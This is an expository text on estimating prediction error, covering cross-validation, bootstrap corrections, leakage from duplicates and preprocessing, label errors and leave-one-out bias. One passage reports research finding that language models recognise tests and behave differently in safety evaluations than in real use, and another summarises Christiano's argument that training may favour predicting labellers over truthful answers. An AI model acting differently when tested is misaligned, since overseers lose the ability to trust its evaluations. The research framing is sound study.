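One computes this score for a range of penalties λ and picks the penalty with the lowest score. Raising λ raises the training error, but it also lowers df and so increases the denominator. The chosen λ can therefore be well above 0, even though training error alone is always lowest at λ = 0.

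Polynomials fitted to twenty points of pure noise with variance σ² illustrate the correction. The ninth-order polynomial has an average training error of 0.5σ² and 10 degrees of freedom, so its GCV score averages 0.5σ²/0.5² = 2σ². The constant has an average training error of 0.95σ² and 1 degree of freedom, so its score averages 0.95σ²/0.95², or about 1.05σ². Choosing the model with the lower average GCV score correctly selects the constant, even though the polynomial has the lower training error.

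Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each example's leverage with the dataset average, which can hide a single memorised label. An example with a residual of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.9 has a leave-one-out residual of 1.0. If the average leverage is 0.1, GCV uses a value of about 0.11 instead.

A more basic limit is that cross-validation can select a model that memorises wrong labels. In the earlier example of 100 similar patients, five have mistyped labels, and the model has one shared column and one column per patient. All the leverages are equal, so GCV and leave-one-out agree exactly. The score is 0.1939 for a vanishingly small penalty and 0.1944 for λ = 2. Cross-validation therefore selects the smallest penalty available, and the model reproduces all five mistyped labels.

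This is the right choice for predicting new patients, because their predictions come from the shared column alone and a larger penalty only shrinks those predictions. A hospital that wants the model to correct its existing records needs another basis for choosing λ, such as an audit of the labels.

### The .632 bootstrap and its repair

Some resampling methods let training error into the estimate. A bootstrap sample consists of n random draws, with replacement, from the n training examples. It misses any given example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.368, so on average it contains about 63.2 per cent of the distinct examples. To keep training error out, one can train a model on each of many such samples and test every example only with models whose samples missed it. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *The .632+ Bootstrap Method*, describe the resulting bootstrap error as a smoothed version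 of cross-validation. It varies less from dataset to dataset than cross-validation does, but it is too high because each model trains on fewer distinct examples.

The .632 bootstrap, which goes back to Efron (1983), offsets this bias with the training error, which is too low:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × bootstrap error

The offset is far too large for a learner that memorises its labels. On coin-flip labels, the nearest-neighbour rule has a training error of 0 and a bootstrap error of about 0.5, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.632 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32, when the true error is 0.5. This breaks the first premise, because more than a third of the weight is on the training error, which is measured on labels whose noise the learner has already seen.

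Efron and Tibshirani's repair, the .632+ bootstrap, reduces the weight on training error when there are signs of memorisation. It uses the no-information error, which is the average loss when one pairs every prediction with every label, whichever patient each belongs to. The repair measures how far the learner has gone from fitting real patterns to fitting nothing but noise:

R = (bootstrap error − training error) / (no-information error − training error)

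and then sets the weight on the bootstrap error to

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R)

with the remaining 1 − w on the training error. When R is 0 the weight is the original 0.632, and when R is 1 the weight is 1. On the coin flips the no-information error is 0.5, so R is 1 and the estimate is the correct 50 per cent.

Between these extremes, the .632+ estimate only partly corrects the old formula's error. Suppose that half of all patients relapse, every patient has plenty of neighbours with the same correct label, and a clerk mistypes one label in twenty at random. The nearest-neighbour prediction disagrees with a new recorded label when exactly one of the two is mistyped, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of the time. The training error is still 0, so R is 0.095/0.5 = 0.19, w is 0.68, and the .632+ estimate is about 6.5 per cent. The old formula gives 6.0 per cent, while leave-one-out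 gives the correct 9.5 per cent on average.

The .632+ bootstrap has still done well in comparisons. Efron and Tibshirani report that it substantially outperformed ordinary cross-validation in 24 simulation experiments. In *Prediction error estimation*, Molinaro and colleagues (2005) found that the .632+ bootstrap, leave-one-out, and five- and ten-fold cross-validation had the lowest mean squared errors for small studies that select their inputs from thousands of candidates. But the .632+ bootstrap was quite biased when the sample was small and the signal strong. Someone who needs a single figure for the error may accept some bias in return for its lower variance. It is a poor choice for detecting memorisation, because the memoriser's perfect training score pulls the error estimate down.

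### Shuffling the labels

A label-permutation check runs the whole training and validation procedure on data in which there is nothing to learn:

1. Shuffle the labels among the patients, so that any remaining link between inputs and labels is due to chance.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including the selection of inputs and the choice of λ, and record the validation score.
3. Do this many times, say 999, with a new shuffle each time.

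If the average score on shuffled labels is clearly better than chance, the procedure is faulty. The .632 bootstrap fails this check because it gives the nearest-neighbour rule an error of about 32 per cent on shuffled labels. A procedure that uses all the labels, including the held-out ones, to select its inputs will also tend to score better than chance.

The shuffled scores also give a p-value for the real score. Suppose cross-validation gives an accuracy of 62 per cent on the real labels, and 14 of the 999 shuffles do at least as well. The p-value counts the real labels as one more arrangement, so it is (14 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.015. If the inputs and labels were unrelated, a score this good would be rare. This comparison doesn't require the held-out losses to be independent, because the training sets overlap in the same way in the shuffled runs as in the real one.

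The label-shuffling check requires that the patients be interchangeable. Suppose every patient's record appears twice, with the same label, and the copies often fall in different folds. On the real data, the nearest-neighbour rule can copy a label from one fold to another and score far above chance. Shuffling the labels record by record gives the two copies unrelated labels, so the shuffled scores drop to chance and the procedure looks sound. The check detects this fault only if the shuffle gives both copies the same label.

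Also, a low p-value indicates only that the labels have some relation to the inputs, and a clinic's faulty coding rule would be enough to create that relation.

### From held-out cases to cases in use

Held-out validation assumes that the held-out cases resemble those the model will be used on, and collecting more data from the same source doesn't make that assumption any truer. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that repeated cross-validation can give very similar scores each time and still measure the wrong task. If a model is meant for hospitals that contributed no training data, randomly splitting patients from five hospitals won't test how well it works at new ones. The split has to hold out whole hospitals, which leaves only five independent cases and a very uncertain score.

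Time causes a similar mismatch, because random folds let a model train on later cases and predict earlier ones. Roth measured the effect of this mismatch on the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In 14 datasets with genuine dates, ignoring time order raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. It had almost no effect in datasets without real change over time.

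Held-out validation also assumes that the predictor treats test cases and real ones alike. This is now a practical concern for language models, because recent ones can often recognise that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models achieved AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed their results substantially. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test score can also make a model look less safe than it is in use.

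## Held-out data that share information with the training data

Validation requires held-out data that are independent of the training data. Duplicate records, repeated measurements of one person and some kinds of preprocessing break this independence, so a model can score well without learning anything that holds for new cases. Systematic label errors also make validation misleading, but in a different way.

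### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a share q of the held-out coin-flip patients also have a copy of their record in the training set. The nearest-neighbour rule gets all of these right and about half of the rest, so its expected accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2

With q = 0.352 this is 67.6 per cent, on labels that nobody can predict.

A share that high is realistic. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages into types such as letters and invoices, which contains 400,000 pages from litigation against American tobacco companies. They found that 35.2 per cent of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The rate was nearly the same for the validation set, so they infer that the copies entered when the benchmark's makers assembled the corpus, not when they split it.

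Another random split wouldn't expose the problem, because it would scatter the copies again. Exposing it requires finding the copies first and keeping each set of them on one side of the split. Searching for exact matches isn't enough with scans, because two scans of the same page differ slightly.

Copying test rows into the training data raises test scores much more for learners that can easily fit single examples. Roth did this with about 2,000 datasets and measured how much the AUC rose. With 10 per cent duplication, the average rise was 1.11 times its standard deviation across datasets for a decision tree with no size limit, and 1.01 times for a nearest-neighbour method. It was 0.78 times for XGBoost, a tree-based method that limits tree depth and penalises large weights by default, and 0.44 times for logistic regression.

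Practitioners sometimes create the copies themselves when one class is rare, either by repeating its examples or by using SMOTE, which blends neighbouring examples into new ones. If they do this before splitting, versions of the same example end up in both the training and held-out data. Across 777 datasets, Roth found that SMOTE and plain repetition inflated scores by almost the same amount. In a related experiment, oversampling before the split raised the AUC by an average of 0.247 with 50 rows and 0.069 with 2,000.

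### Several records from one person or recording

Two records can share information without being copies. Datasets for recognising drones by their radio signals often consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments, and all the segments of a recording share its background interference. A learner can therefore memorise which background goes with which drone. If the segments are split at random, doing so will also raise its score on the held-out data, because segments of the same recording end up in both the training and held-out sets.

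Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, shows the mechanism with artificial data. Each segment has 20 features. Only the first differs between the two classes, and the best possible rule based on it is right about 65 per cent of the time. The other 19 contain an offset that is constant throughout a recording and unrelated to its class. Eight recordings per class give 16 offsets in 19 dimensions. Cover's theorem implies that a flat boundary can separate that few points under any labelling, so even a linear learner can memorise each recording's label.

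Shulman trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on these data. With no offset, its accuracy was 62.8 per cent under a random split of the segments and 61.7 per cent when he held out whole recordings, which tests the real task. When the offsets had twice the standard deviation of the noise, accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent under the random split but fell to 51.5 per cent on held-out recordings.

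He then tested real recordings of two drone models from the public DroneRF dataset. The macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, fell from 0.74 under a random split to about chance, 0.46, when he held out whole recordings. His interval of 0.44 to 0.47 around the lower score is too narrow, because he computed it by resampling segments and the dataset has only four recordings of each drone. Holding out one recording also leaves fewer training recordings of its drone than of the other, which can itself push a score below chance.

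Text data can have the same problem. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages, mainly in Kinyarwanda, by urgency. For the first version, a program generated a million rows by combining 184 symptom phrases with varying openings, time expressions and closing lines. The symptom phrase alone determined the label. One of the two test splits held out whole families of rows, and none of its rows appeared word for word in the training data. Yet all 114,321 test rows contained a symptom phrase that was also in the training data, so a model could score well by memorising one label per phrase. The project's records had included this figure from the start, but nobody had read that field.

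### Grouped splitting and its cost

As with the five hospitals, the remedy is to hold out whole groups, so that all records from one person, recording or phrase fall on the same side of the split. Holding out single records doesn't help. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of a dataset with a scan of each eye, where holding out a patient's left-eye scan leaves the right-eye scan in the training set.

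The groups aren't always visible in the data. In the second version of KinyaMed, most medical complaints had two phrasings, one for the patient and one for a relative. Bayizere's first grouping rule compared the texts, and it put the two phrasings in different groups for 60 of the 61 complaints that had both. He notes that no surviving script reproduces this count. The two phrasings often shared too few words for any similarity threshold to group them together. He could group them only because the project had recorded which complaint each one expressed.

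Grouping can leave few independent cases, as with the brain recordings from 30 people. One KinyaMed test set has 17,942 rows built from only nine sentences, so its 95 per cent Hoeffding margin is 45 percentage points, rather than the 1 point it would be if every row were independent. Four of the nine sentences describe critical cases, so a model that consistently misreads one of them loses about 25 percentage points of measured recall for critical cases. Bayizere's software gives no verdict on this test set.

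A random split can still be the right test if the model will be used on the same groups it was trained on. For example, a hospital that wants to fill in missing readings for patients already in its training data will have their other readings to work from, so a test that withheld whole patients would make the task look harder than it is. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, accepts this argument for interpolation within known recordings, but notes that forecasting often requires a split that preserves time order. The argument doesn't justify reporting a random-split score as accuracy on new patients.

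Sharing a recording between training and test data does not always inflate the score by a clearly measurable amount. In the same study, Shulman trained a network to predict the flight of a small drone, and replaced a quarter of its training windows with windows from the test flights, keeping everything else the same. The average position error after one second fell by 12.1 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The 95 per cent interval for the change, −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, just included zero, so the result was negative under the rule he had fixed in advance. The errors after half a second and two seconds fell by more than chance would easily explain, but he had classed those measurements as secondary. An earlier version had suggested a large effect, partly because it didn't give the two networks comparable training data.

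### Choosing inputs before the split

Preprocessing can leak labels even when every patient is independent and appears only once. Suppose a laboratory has 62 tissue samples, labels assigned by coin flip, and measurements of 2,000 unrelated genes. By chance, the gene that best matches the labels will typically have a correlation of about 0.44 with them. If the laboratory picks that gene using all 62 samples and then runs cross-validation, the correlation is partly due to the held-out labels, which influenced the choice of gene even though the learner never receives them.

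Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed this on a real colon cancer dataset of the same size. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time used a support vector machine to discard the least useful genes step by step. When they chose the genes before cross-validation, the average leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10 per cent with eight. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error was between 40 and 45 per cent, as expected for shuffled labels with 40 tumours and 22 normal samples.

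The fault also affected published results on the real labels. Choosing three genes before cross-validation gave an error of 6.5 per cent on the colon data and zero on a leukaemia dataset, in line with earlier reports. When Ambroise and McLachlan selected the genes inside each fold, they estimated errors of about 15 and 5 per cent. The genes did carry information about the cancers, but less than the original validation results indicated.

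Target encoding leaks labels even more directly. It replaces a category, such as a patient's postcode, with the average label of everyone in that category. If only one patient has a certain postcode and the encoding uses all the data, the encoded value is that patient's own label. Scaling a column to mean zero, by contrast, uses no labels, so it leaks almost no information about the held-out labels. The remedy for all these steps is to repeat them inside each fold, using only that fold's training examples.

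### Which kinds of leakage mattered in 2,047 datasets

Roth compared the size of these faults on two-class datasets with 100 to 946,799 rows and a median of 1,901. For each fault, he ran five-fold cross-validation twice on the same folds, once correctly and once with the fault added, and recorded the difference in AUC. He also assigned half of the datasets to a confirmation group, where every effect he could test appeared again.

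| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the inputs using all rows | 0.000 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Copying test rows into training (10% duplication) | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Selecting inputs before the split, with more than one input per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Target encoding using all rows | 0.021 |
| Picking the best of ten models by test score | 0.040 |

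Selecting inputs before the split added only 0.001 to the AUC in datasets with few inputs per row, but up to 0.10 where there were about as many inputs as rows. This fits the gene example, because more candidate inputs give more chances of a lucky correlation. Applying scaling, encoding and another label-free step together to the full data lowered the AUC by 0.007. Roth concludes that textbooks give too much attention to scaling and too little to model selection.

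Part of the 0.040 figure for picking among ten models is a real difference in quality, because Roth compared the best of the ten with one chosen at random. He attributes about 90 per cent of the figure to luck at the median dataset size, assuming that any gain from choosing the best of ten random seeds for one model is luck. He measured that gain as 0.045 in one experiment, but as 0.016 for random forests in another. With the lower value, luck would explain much less of the 0.040.

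The ranking may not carry over to other kinds of data either. Roth added the faults artificially and tested grouped records on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, where ignoring the groups raised the AUC by 0.01. In the drone recordings, by contrast, all of the apparent skill came from ignoring the groups. Public datasets seldom keep the identity columns needed to test for this effect.

### When the labellers are consistently wrong

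A better split can't help if the training and held-out labels are wrong in the same way. Suppose the clinic's coding rule for nursing-home patients mislabels 5 per cent of all patients, and every other label is correct. A predictor that always gives the true outcome scores 95 per cent on held-out labels, while one that reproduces the rule's errors and is otherwise correct scores 100 per cent.

The two predictors disagree on 5 per cent of patients, and the copier is scored as correct each time. Cross-validation will therefore choose the copier, which is the wrong predictor, and more data make that choice more certain. With 100 held-out patients, the chance that the predictors agree on all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

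No analysis of those inputs and recorded labels alone can detect the error, because a second clinic could have exactly the same inputs and labels with every label correct. Every fit, penalty and validation score would be the same at both clinics. A strong penalty might suppress the faulty rule at the first clinic, but it would then suppress a true pattern at the second.

Only an outside check can reveal the error. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a doctor who rechecks a random sample of 59 records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong label, provided the doctor doesn't follow the coding rule that caused the errors.

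### Audits of test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) carried out such a check on ten widely used datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Software flagged test labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent, ranging from 0.15 per cent in MNIST to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For ImageNet it was about 6 per cent, but an expert review that included unflagged images suggested it was closer to 20 per cent.

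Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors were mainly systematic. They compared 34 ImageNet models on the images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The images were held out, so NASNet couldn't have memorised their labels in training. Across the full test set the ranking barely changed, because these images made up only about 3 per cent of it.

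Some reversal was bound to occur, because a prediction that matches the wrong label can't also match the corrected one. The correction method may also have favoured ResNet-18. The alternative labels shown to workers were predictions from ResNet-50, a larger network of the same design, and the comparison included only images for which the workers had accepted that prediction. Northcutt and colleagues report the same trend among 13 CIFAR-10 models. They leave open whether large models learn the labellers' habits from the training data or whether designers have tuned these models to the faulty test labels.

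Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 labels of the scanned pages and judged about 10.5 per cent of them wrong, from 1.5 per cent for pages labelled as résumés to 31.3 per cent for those labelled as letters. If the test set has the average error rate, a predictor that is always right would score 89.5 per cent. The best published model scores 98.8 per cent, so its predictions differ from the labels on only 1.2 per cent of the test pages. It must therefore reproduce the wrong label on at least 9.3 per cent of the pages, which is nearly nine tenths of the mislabelled ones. Either the mistakes follow a pattern that the model has learned, or its training data include near-duplicates of the test pages with the same wrong labels.

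The pages also contain a shortcut that no split of this corpus would expose. Lawyers' identification codes appear on 92 per cent of the pages, and Larson and Leach predicted the document type with 69 per cent accuracy from features of the codes alone. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's score by 11 points. The codes help predict document type in this archive but not elsewhere, so only testing on documents from another source can show how much a model depends on them.

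Recent audits have found similar faults in tests for language models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules and to older datasets that benchmark makers copied without checking. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, matched 78 per cent of the labels that the audit identified as wrong, while comparable models matched 38 per cent. The likely explanations are that the benchmark had leaked into the reward model's training data or that developers had tuned the model too closely to the benchmark.

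Some models don't repeat the labellers' mistakes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Its audit flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs as suspect, and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 191 of those labels wrong. On the disputed pairs, three chatbots tended to choose the answer that the AI judges preferred, and lost marks because the human labels disagreed. But AI judges also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, they missed about a third of the wrong labels that the project's annotator found. Judges and chatbots may also share preferences that the human labellers don't.

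### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, discusses what label errors could mean for a system that knows more than its labellers. He imagines training an AI both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. People supply the training answers for questions they can answer reliably. The hope is that the AI will learn to report what it knows, even on questions that no person could answer.

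Another way to do well in training is to predict what a person would say. The two approaches give the same answers wherever people are right, but they come apart on questions that people get wrong or can't answer. Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour predicting people:

- If the human answers contain predictable errors, a predictor that reproduces them has a lower training loss than one that answers truthfully.
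- If the task already requires the AI to predict people, it can reuse that ability. To answer truthfully, it may have to learn a new way of translating its knowledge into human language.

The objection is that truthful answering may be easier to learn than predicting people's answers, because a model that predicts people has to represent their mistakes as well as the facts. Christiano reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect sufficiently capable models to generalise to truthful answering.

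The penalty formula shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose the labels are wrong in a predictable way on 5 per cent of n training questions, and the loss counts wrong answers. Truthful answering then costs 0.05n in training loss. If it is also simpler by an amount C, it saves λC in penalty, so training prefers it as long as

0.05n < λC

With λC = 100, truthful answering scores better up to 2,000 questions and worse beyond that, because its advantage in simplicity is fixed while errors accumulate with the data. Tuning λ on held-out answers from the same people makes the problem worse, because a λ small enough to let the learner copy their errors scores better on those answers. Christiano's second reason also casts doubt on the size of C, which could even be negative for an AI that already has a good model of people.

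Correcting the labels would remove Christiano's first reason but not his second. If every human answer is right, a model that predicts what people would say and a model that answers truthfully both score 100 per cent, so testing on held-out questions of this kind can't distinguish them. Christiano was reasonably optimistic that some training method could deal with both reasons, but he didn't think his own attempt had succeeded and expected further obstacles.

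## Inferring held-out labels from the way the data were split

Held-out labels can leak even when no two records are related and no preprocessing step uses the labels. A dataset contains a fixed number of labels of each class, so holding some out changes the class balance of the rest. The training labels then carry information about the held-out ones. The effect is strongest under leave-one-out, where only one label is held out.

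### Ten labels, five of each class

Suppose ten patients have labels unrelated to their measurements, five "yes" and five "no", and each patient is held out in turn. Holding out a "yes" leaves four "yes" and five "no" labels for training, and holding out a "no" leaves five and four. A rule that ignores the measurements and predicts the less common training label is therefore right all ten times, while one that predicts the more common label is always wrong. On new patients, each rule would be right about half the time.

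In *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, Kohavi (1995) used the majority rule to show how leave-one-out can fail. His data were measurements of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. Always predicting one species would be right a third of the time, but the majority rule had an estimated accuracy of 0 per cent under leave-one-out. Every fold gave the same result, so the estimate looked perfectly stable. When he repeatedly trained on a random two thirds of the flowers and tested on the rest, the rule's accuracy averaged 21.68 per cent.

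The expected leave-one-out error still equals the expected population error of a learner trained on one example fewer, a standard theorem that *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) uses in a proof. The leave-one-out expectation covers every set of labels that could have occurred. If the ten labels are independent coin tosses, 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain exactly five of each class, and the rarer-label rule scores 100 per cent on them. On any other sequence, it always predicts the label that is rarer overall and scores 40 per cent or less. Its average score over all 1,024 sequences is exactly 50 per cent.

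The average doesn't help a laboratory with a single, exactly balanced dataset. The theorem doesn't apply at all if the laboratory deliberately recruited five patients who relapsed and five who didn't, because the labels are then not drawn independently. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) point out in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that researchers also create exact balance by discarding surplus examples of the more common class.

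### What the training mean reveals

Exact balance matters for accuracy, but the leak itself exists at any balance. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let μ be the mean of all N labels. With example j held out, the mean of the training labels is

μ₋ⱼ = (μN − yⱼ)/(N − 1)

The total μN is the same in every fold, so the training mean is linear in the held-out label, with a slope of −1/(N − 1). Its correlation with that label across the folds is exactly −1, whatever the data and the learner, and this holds for numerical labels too. With yes-or-no labels, the training mean takes two values, which differ by 1/(N − 1). In the ten-patient example, it is 4/9 when the held-out label is "yes" and 5/9 when it is "no".

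Austin, Pe'er and Korem call this negative correlation distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (*Science Advances*, 2025; preprint 2024). They demonstrated the leak with a rule that outputs the negative of the training mean. With the ten patients, it gives every held-out "yes" a score of −4/9 and every held-out "no" a score of −5/9. All 25 pairs of a "yes" and a "no" are therefore in the right order, and the AUC is 1.0. The same happens on any dataset that contains both classes. When the rule is trained on all ten patients and applied to new ones, it gives everyone −0.5, so the AUC is 0.5.

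Averaging over possible datasets doesn't remove this error. The AUC compares predictions for different patients, and under leave-one-out those predictions come from different models. The theorem about expected error doesn't apply to the AUC because the AUC is not an average of losses on single examples.

Larger folds reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. On 250 to 300 random labels, half of them "yes", the negative-mean rule averaged an AUC of 0.76 with four examples per fold. With only 10 per cent "yes" labels, the average was 0.88. Even with 100 examples per fold, the rule averaged 0.55.

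### Ordinary learners score below chance

The negative-mean rule is contrived, and a label-permutation check would expose it because its AUC is also 1.0 on shuffled labels. Ordinary learners have the opposite problem, even when nobody is trying to exploit the split. When a regularised model finds little pattern in the inputs, its predictions stay close to the mean of its training labels. That mean is higher when the held-out label is "no", so the model tends to rank the "no" patients above the "yes" patients.

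Austin and colleagues measured this on random labels with 20 random inputs, at class balances from 10 to 90 per cent. A fair evaluation would give an AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a ridge penalty averaged 0.23, while a random forest and a five-nearest-neighbour rule, whose predictions were further from the mean, both averaged 0.48. The documentation for *RebalancedCV*, the group's software from the Korem Lab, includes an example with 100 random labels in which a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.00.

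A calculation shows why the size of the bias varies so much. Suppose there are 100 patients, and each prediction is the training mean plus a contribution from the inputs, modelled as normally distributed noise. The training mean is 1/99, or about 0.01, lower for a held-out "yes" than for a held-out "no". If the contribution from the inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1, this shift hardly matters and the AUC is 0.47. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the AUC is 0.24, and at 0.001 it is practically zero. A stronger penalty shrinks the contribution from the inputs but not the shift in the mean.

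The same bias exists in k-fold cross-validation. Take a model that predicts the training mean for everyone, with n examples in equal folds of m. Let A be the sum, over one fold, of each label's deviation from the overall mean ȳ. The prediction for that fold is

ȳ − A/(n − m)

so a fold with more "yes" labels than average gets a lower prediction. Multiplying predictions by labels and adding up gives a covariance proportional to −ΣA², with one term per fold. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (2018) proves in this way that the correlation between predictions and labels is always negative unless every fold has the same mean label.

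### Pooling predictions from different folds

There are two ways to compute an AUC from k-fold cross-validation. One can pool the held-out predictions from all the folds and rank them together, or compute a separate AUC in each fold and average the results. Parker and colleagues showed that pooling causes the bias. For a classifier that estimates probabilities,

log odds of "yes" = log(likelihood ratio of the inputs) + log(share of "yes" / share of "no")

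where the shares come from the training labels. The last term is the same for every patient in a fold, so it can't change their order within the fold. It does differ between folds, and it is higher in the folds that contain fewer "yes" patients. Pooling therefore places too many "no" patients near the top. When the inputs carry little signal, the first term is small and the shares largely determine the order.

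In Parker and colleagues' simulations with ten folds, the pooled AUC on random data could be below 0.3, while the per-fold average stayed at 0.5. They found the same pattern in gene measurements from 98 breast cancer patients. A classifier that assigns each case to the nearest class mean and ignores the class shares did not show this bias. Because the bias affects some classifiers and not others, pooling can favour the wrong model. In one simulation, pooling made a linear support vector machine look worse than a more flexible one, although the linear one was clearly better once the bias was removed.

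Averaging AUCs across folds requires every fold to contain both classes. Leave-one-out has a single prediction per fold, so pooling the predictions is the only way to get an AUC from it. One alternative is to hold out one "yes" and one "no" together, check whether the same model ranks them correctly, and repeat this for many pairs.

Scores that don't depend on ranking are less vulnerable. After the *Science Advances* paper came out, someone asked on the forum for Stan, a statistical modelling language, what it meant for Stan's leave-one-out tools. Someone replied in the thread, *Recent paper*, that the bias had long been known and is smaller for smooth measures such as the log score (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred). The replier added that two models tested on the same data are likely to have similar biases, so the difference between their log scores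 is even less affected. They expected any remaining bias to be much smaller than the uncertainty in such a comparison, though they based this on experience, not extensive simulations. They agreed that the bias can be larger for classification accuracy and AUC, and that balancing may help there.

### A bias towards weak penalties

Leave-one-out AUC is a poor guide to how much regularisation a model needs, because its bias grows with the penalty. On random data, where no model can predict better than chance, Austin and colleagues found an AUC of 0 for all the strongly penalised logistic regressions and an average of 0.48 at the weakest penalty. Anyone who chose between these models by AUC would pick the weakest penalty, which leaves the learner most free to memorise labels.

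They found a similar effect in real data from melanoma patients, when predicting harmful side effects of immunotherapy from measurements of T cells. Of the 13 penalty strengths they tried, those that scored best under leave-one-out were at least four orders of magnitude weaker than those that scored best after they corrected the bias. Choosing the penalty by a separate cross-validation inside each training set didn't solve the problem. On random data, the outer leave-one-out score was still below 0.5.

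Leave-one-out squared error, the usual score for setting a ridge penalty, doesn't have this systematic fault. It averages losses on single examples, so if the examples are independent draws, the theorem about expected error applies at every penalty strength.

### Rebalancing the training set

Austin and colleagues fix this by removing one more training example, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out one. In the ten-patient example, this leaves four "yes" and four "no" patients in the training set, whichever label is held out. The training mean is therefore the same in every fold and doesn't reveal the held-out label. With this change, the negative-mean rule had an AUC of 0.5 on random data, and logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.5. Parker and colleagues had already proposed essentially the same method in 2007, under the name balanced leave-one-out.

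Austin and colleagues tested rebalancing on 49 public datasets, using 50 random rows from the two most common classes in each. The median AUC of a penalised logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under leave-one-out, whereas none was below 0.4 after rebalancing. An AUC of 0 means that the model ranks every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the split. When the models received only a two-number summary of the inputs (the first two principal components), the median was 0.73 with leave-one-out and 0.77 with rebalancing, but a quarter of the leave-one-out scores were at or below 0.06.

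The difference was much smaller when Austin and colleagues repeated published analyses. Rebalancing raised the AUC by 0.005 for predicting premature birth, by 0.016 for the side effects of immunotherapy, and by 0.006 and 0.021 for two models of chronic fatigue syndrome. These gains are improvements in measurement, although Austin and colleagues describe them as improvements in performance. The model that a hospital would finally install is trained on all the data with the same settings, so it is the same with or without rebalancing.

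Rebalancing has limits:

- For numerical labels there is often no example whose removal exactly cancels the shift. Austin and colleagues remove the one that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it, since overshooting could inflate the score. This reduces the correlation but doesn't eliminate it.
- Rebalancing equalises only the labelled classes. Parker and colleagues warn that if a class contains unrecognised subgroups, such as two forms of one disease, their shares can still differ between folds.
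- It discards data, though under leave-one-out with two classes the loss is only one example per fold.

With larger folds, one can instead stratify, which means giving every fold the same share of each class, but this works only if the numbers divide exactly. Using folds of five patients, Austin and colleagues got an unbiased average AUC of 0.50 when 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the labels were "yes". The AUC was below 0.45 when the share was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, because a fold can't contain, for example, two and a half "yes" labels.

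Austin and colleagues show in a 2024 preprint that trying to fix the problem by adjusting each prediction for the training mean, instead of changing the folds, can turn a harmless learner into a version of the negative-mean rule. The nearest-neighbour rule outputs only 0 or 1, so when the labels are coin flips, it ties about half of all pairs made up of one "yes" and one "no" patient. Subtracting the training mean breaks every tie correctly, because the mean is lower when the held-out label is "yes". Another quarter of the pairs were already in the right order, so the AUC rises to about 0.75 even though the labels are random. In the preprint's simulations, a similar adjustment gave AUCs above 0.8 when one class was very rare.

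### Leave-one-out target encoding

The formula for the training mean also appears in a variant of target encoding. Averaging the labels of everyone in a category lets each patient's own label into that patient's inputs. To prevent this, analysts sometimes use leave-one-out encoding, which averages over the other members only. If a category has n members whose labels add up to S, member i gets the value

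(S − yᵢ)/(n − 1)

Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) showed in *CatBoost* that leaving out each patient's own label doesn't stop the leak. Suppose five patients share a postcode and three of them relapsed, so S is 3. Each patient who relapsed gets (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and each of the others gets 3/4 = 0.75. A decision tree that splits this column at 0.625 gets all five labels right, because the values are all computed from the same total and differ only in the label left out.

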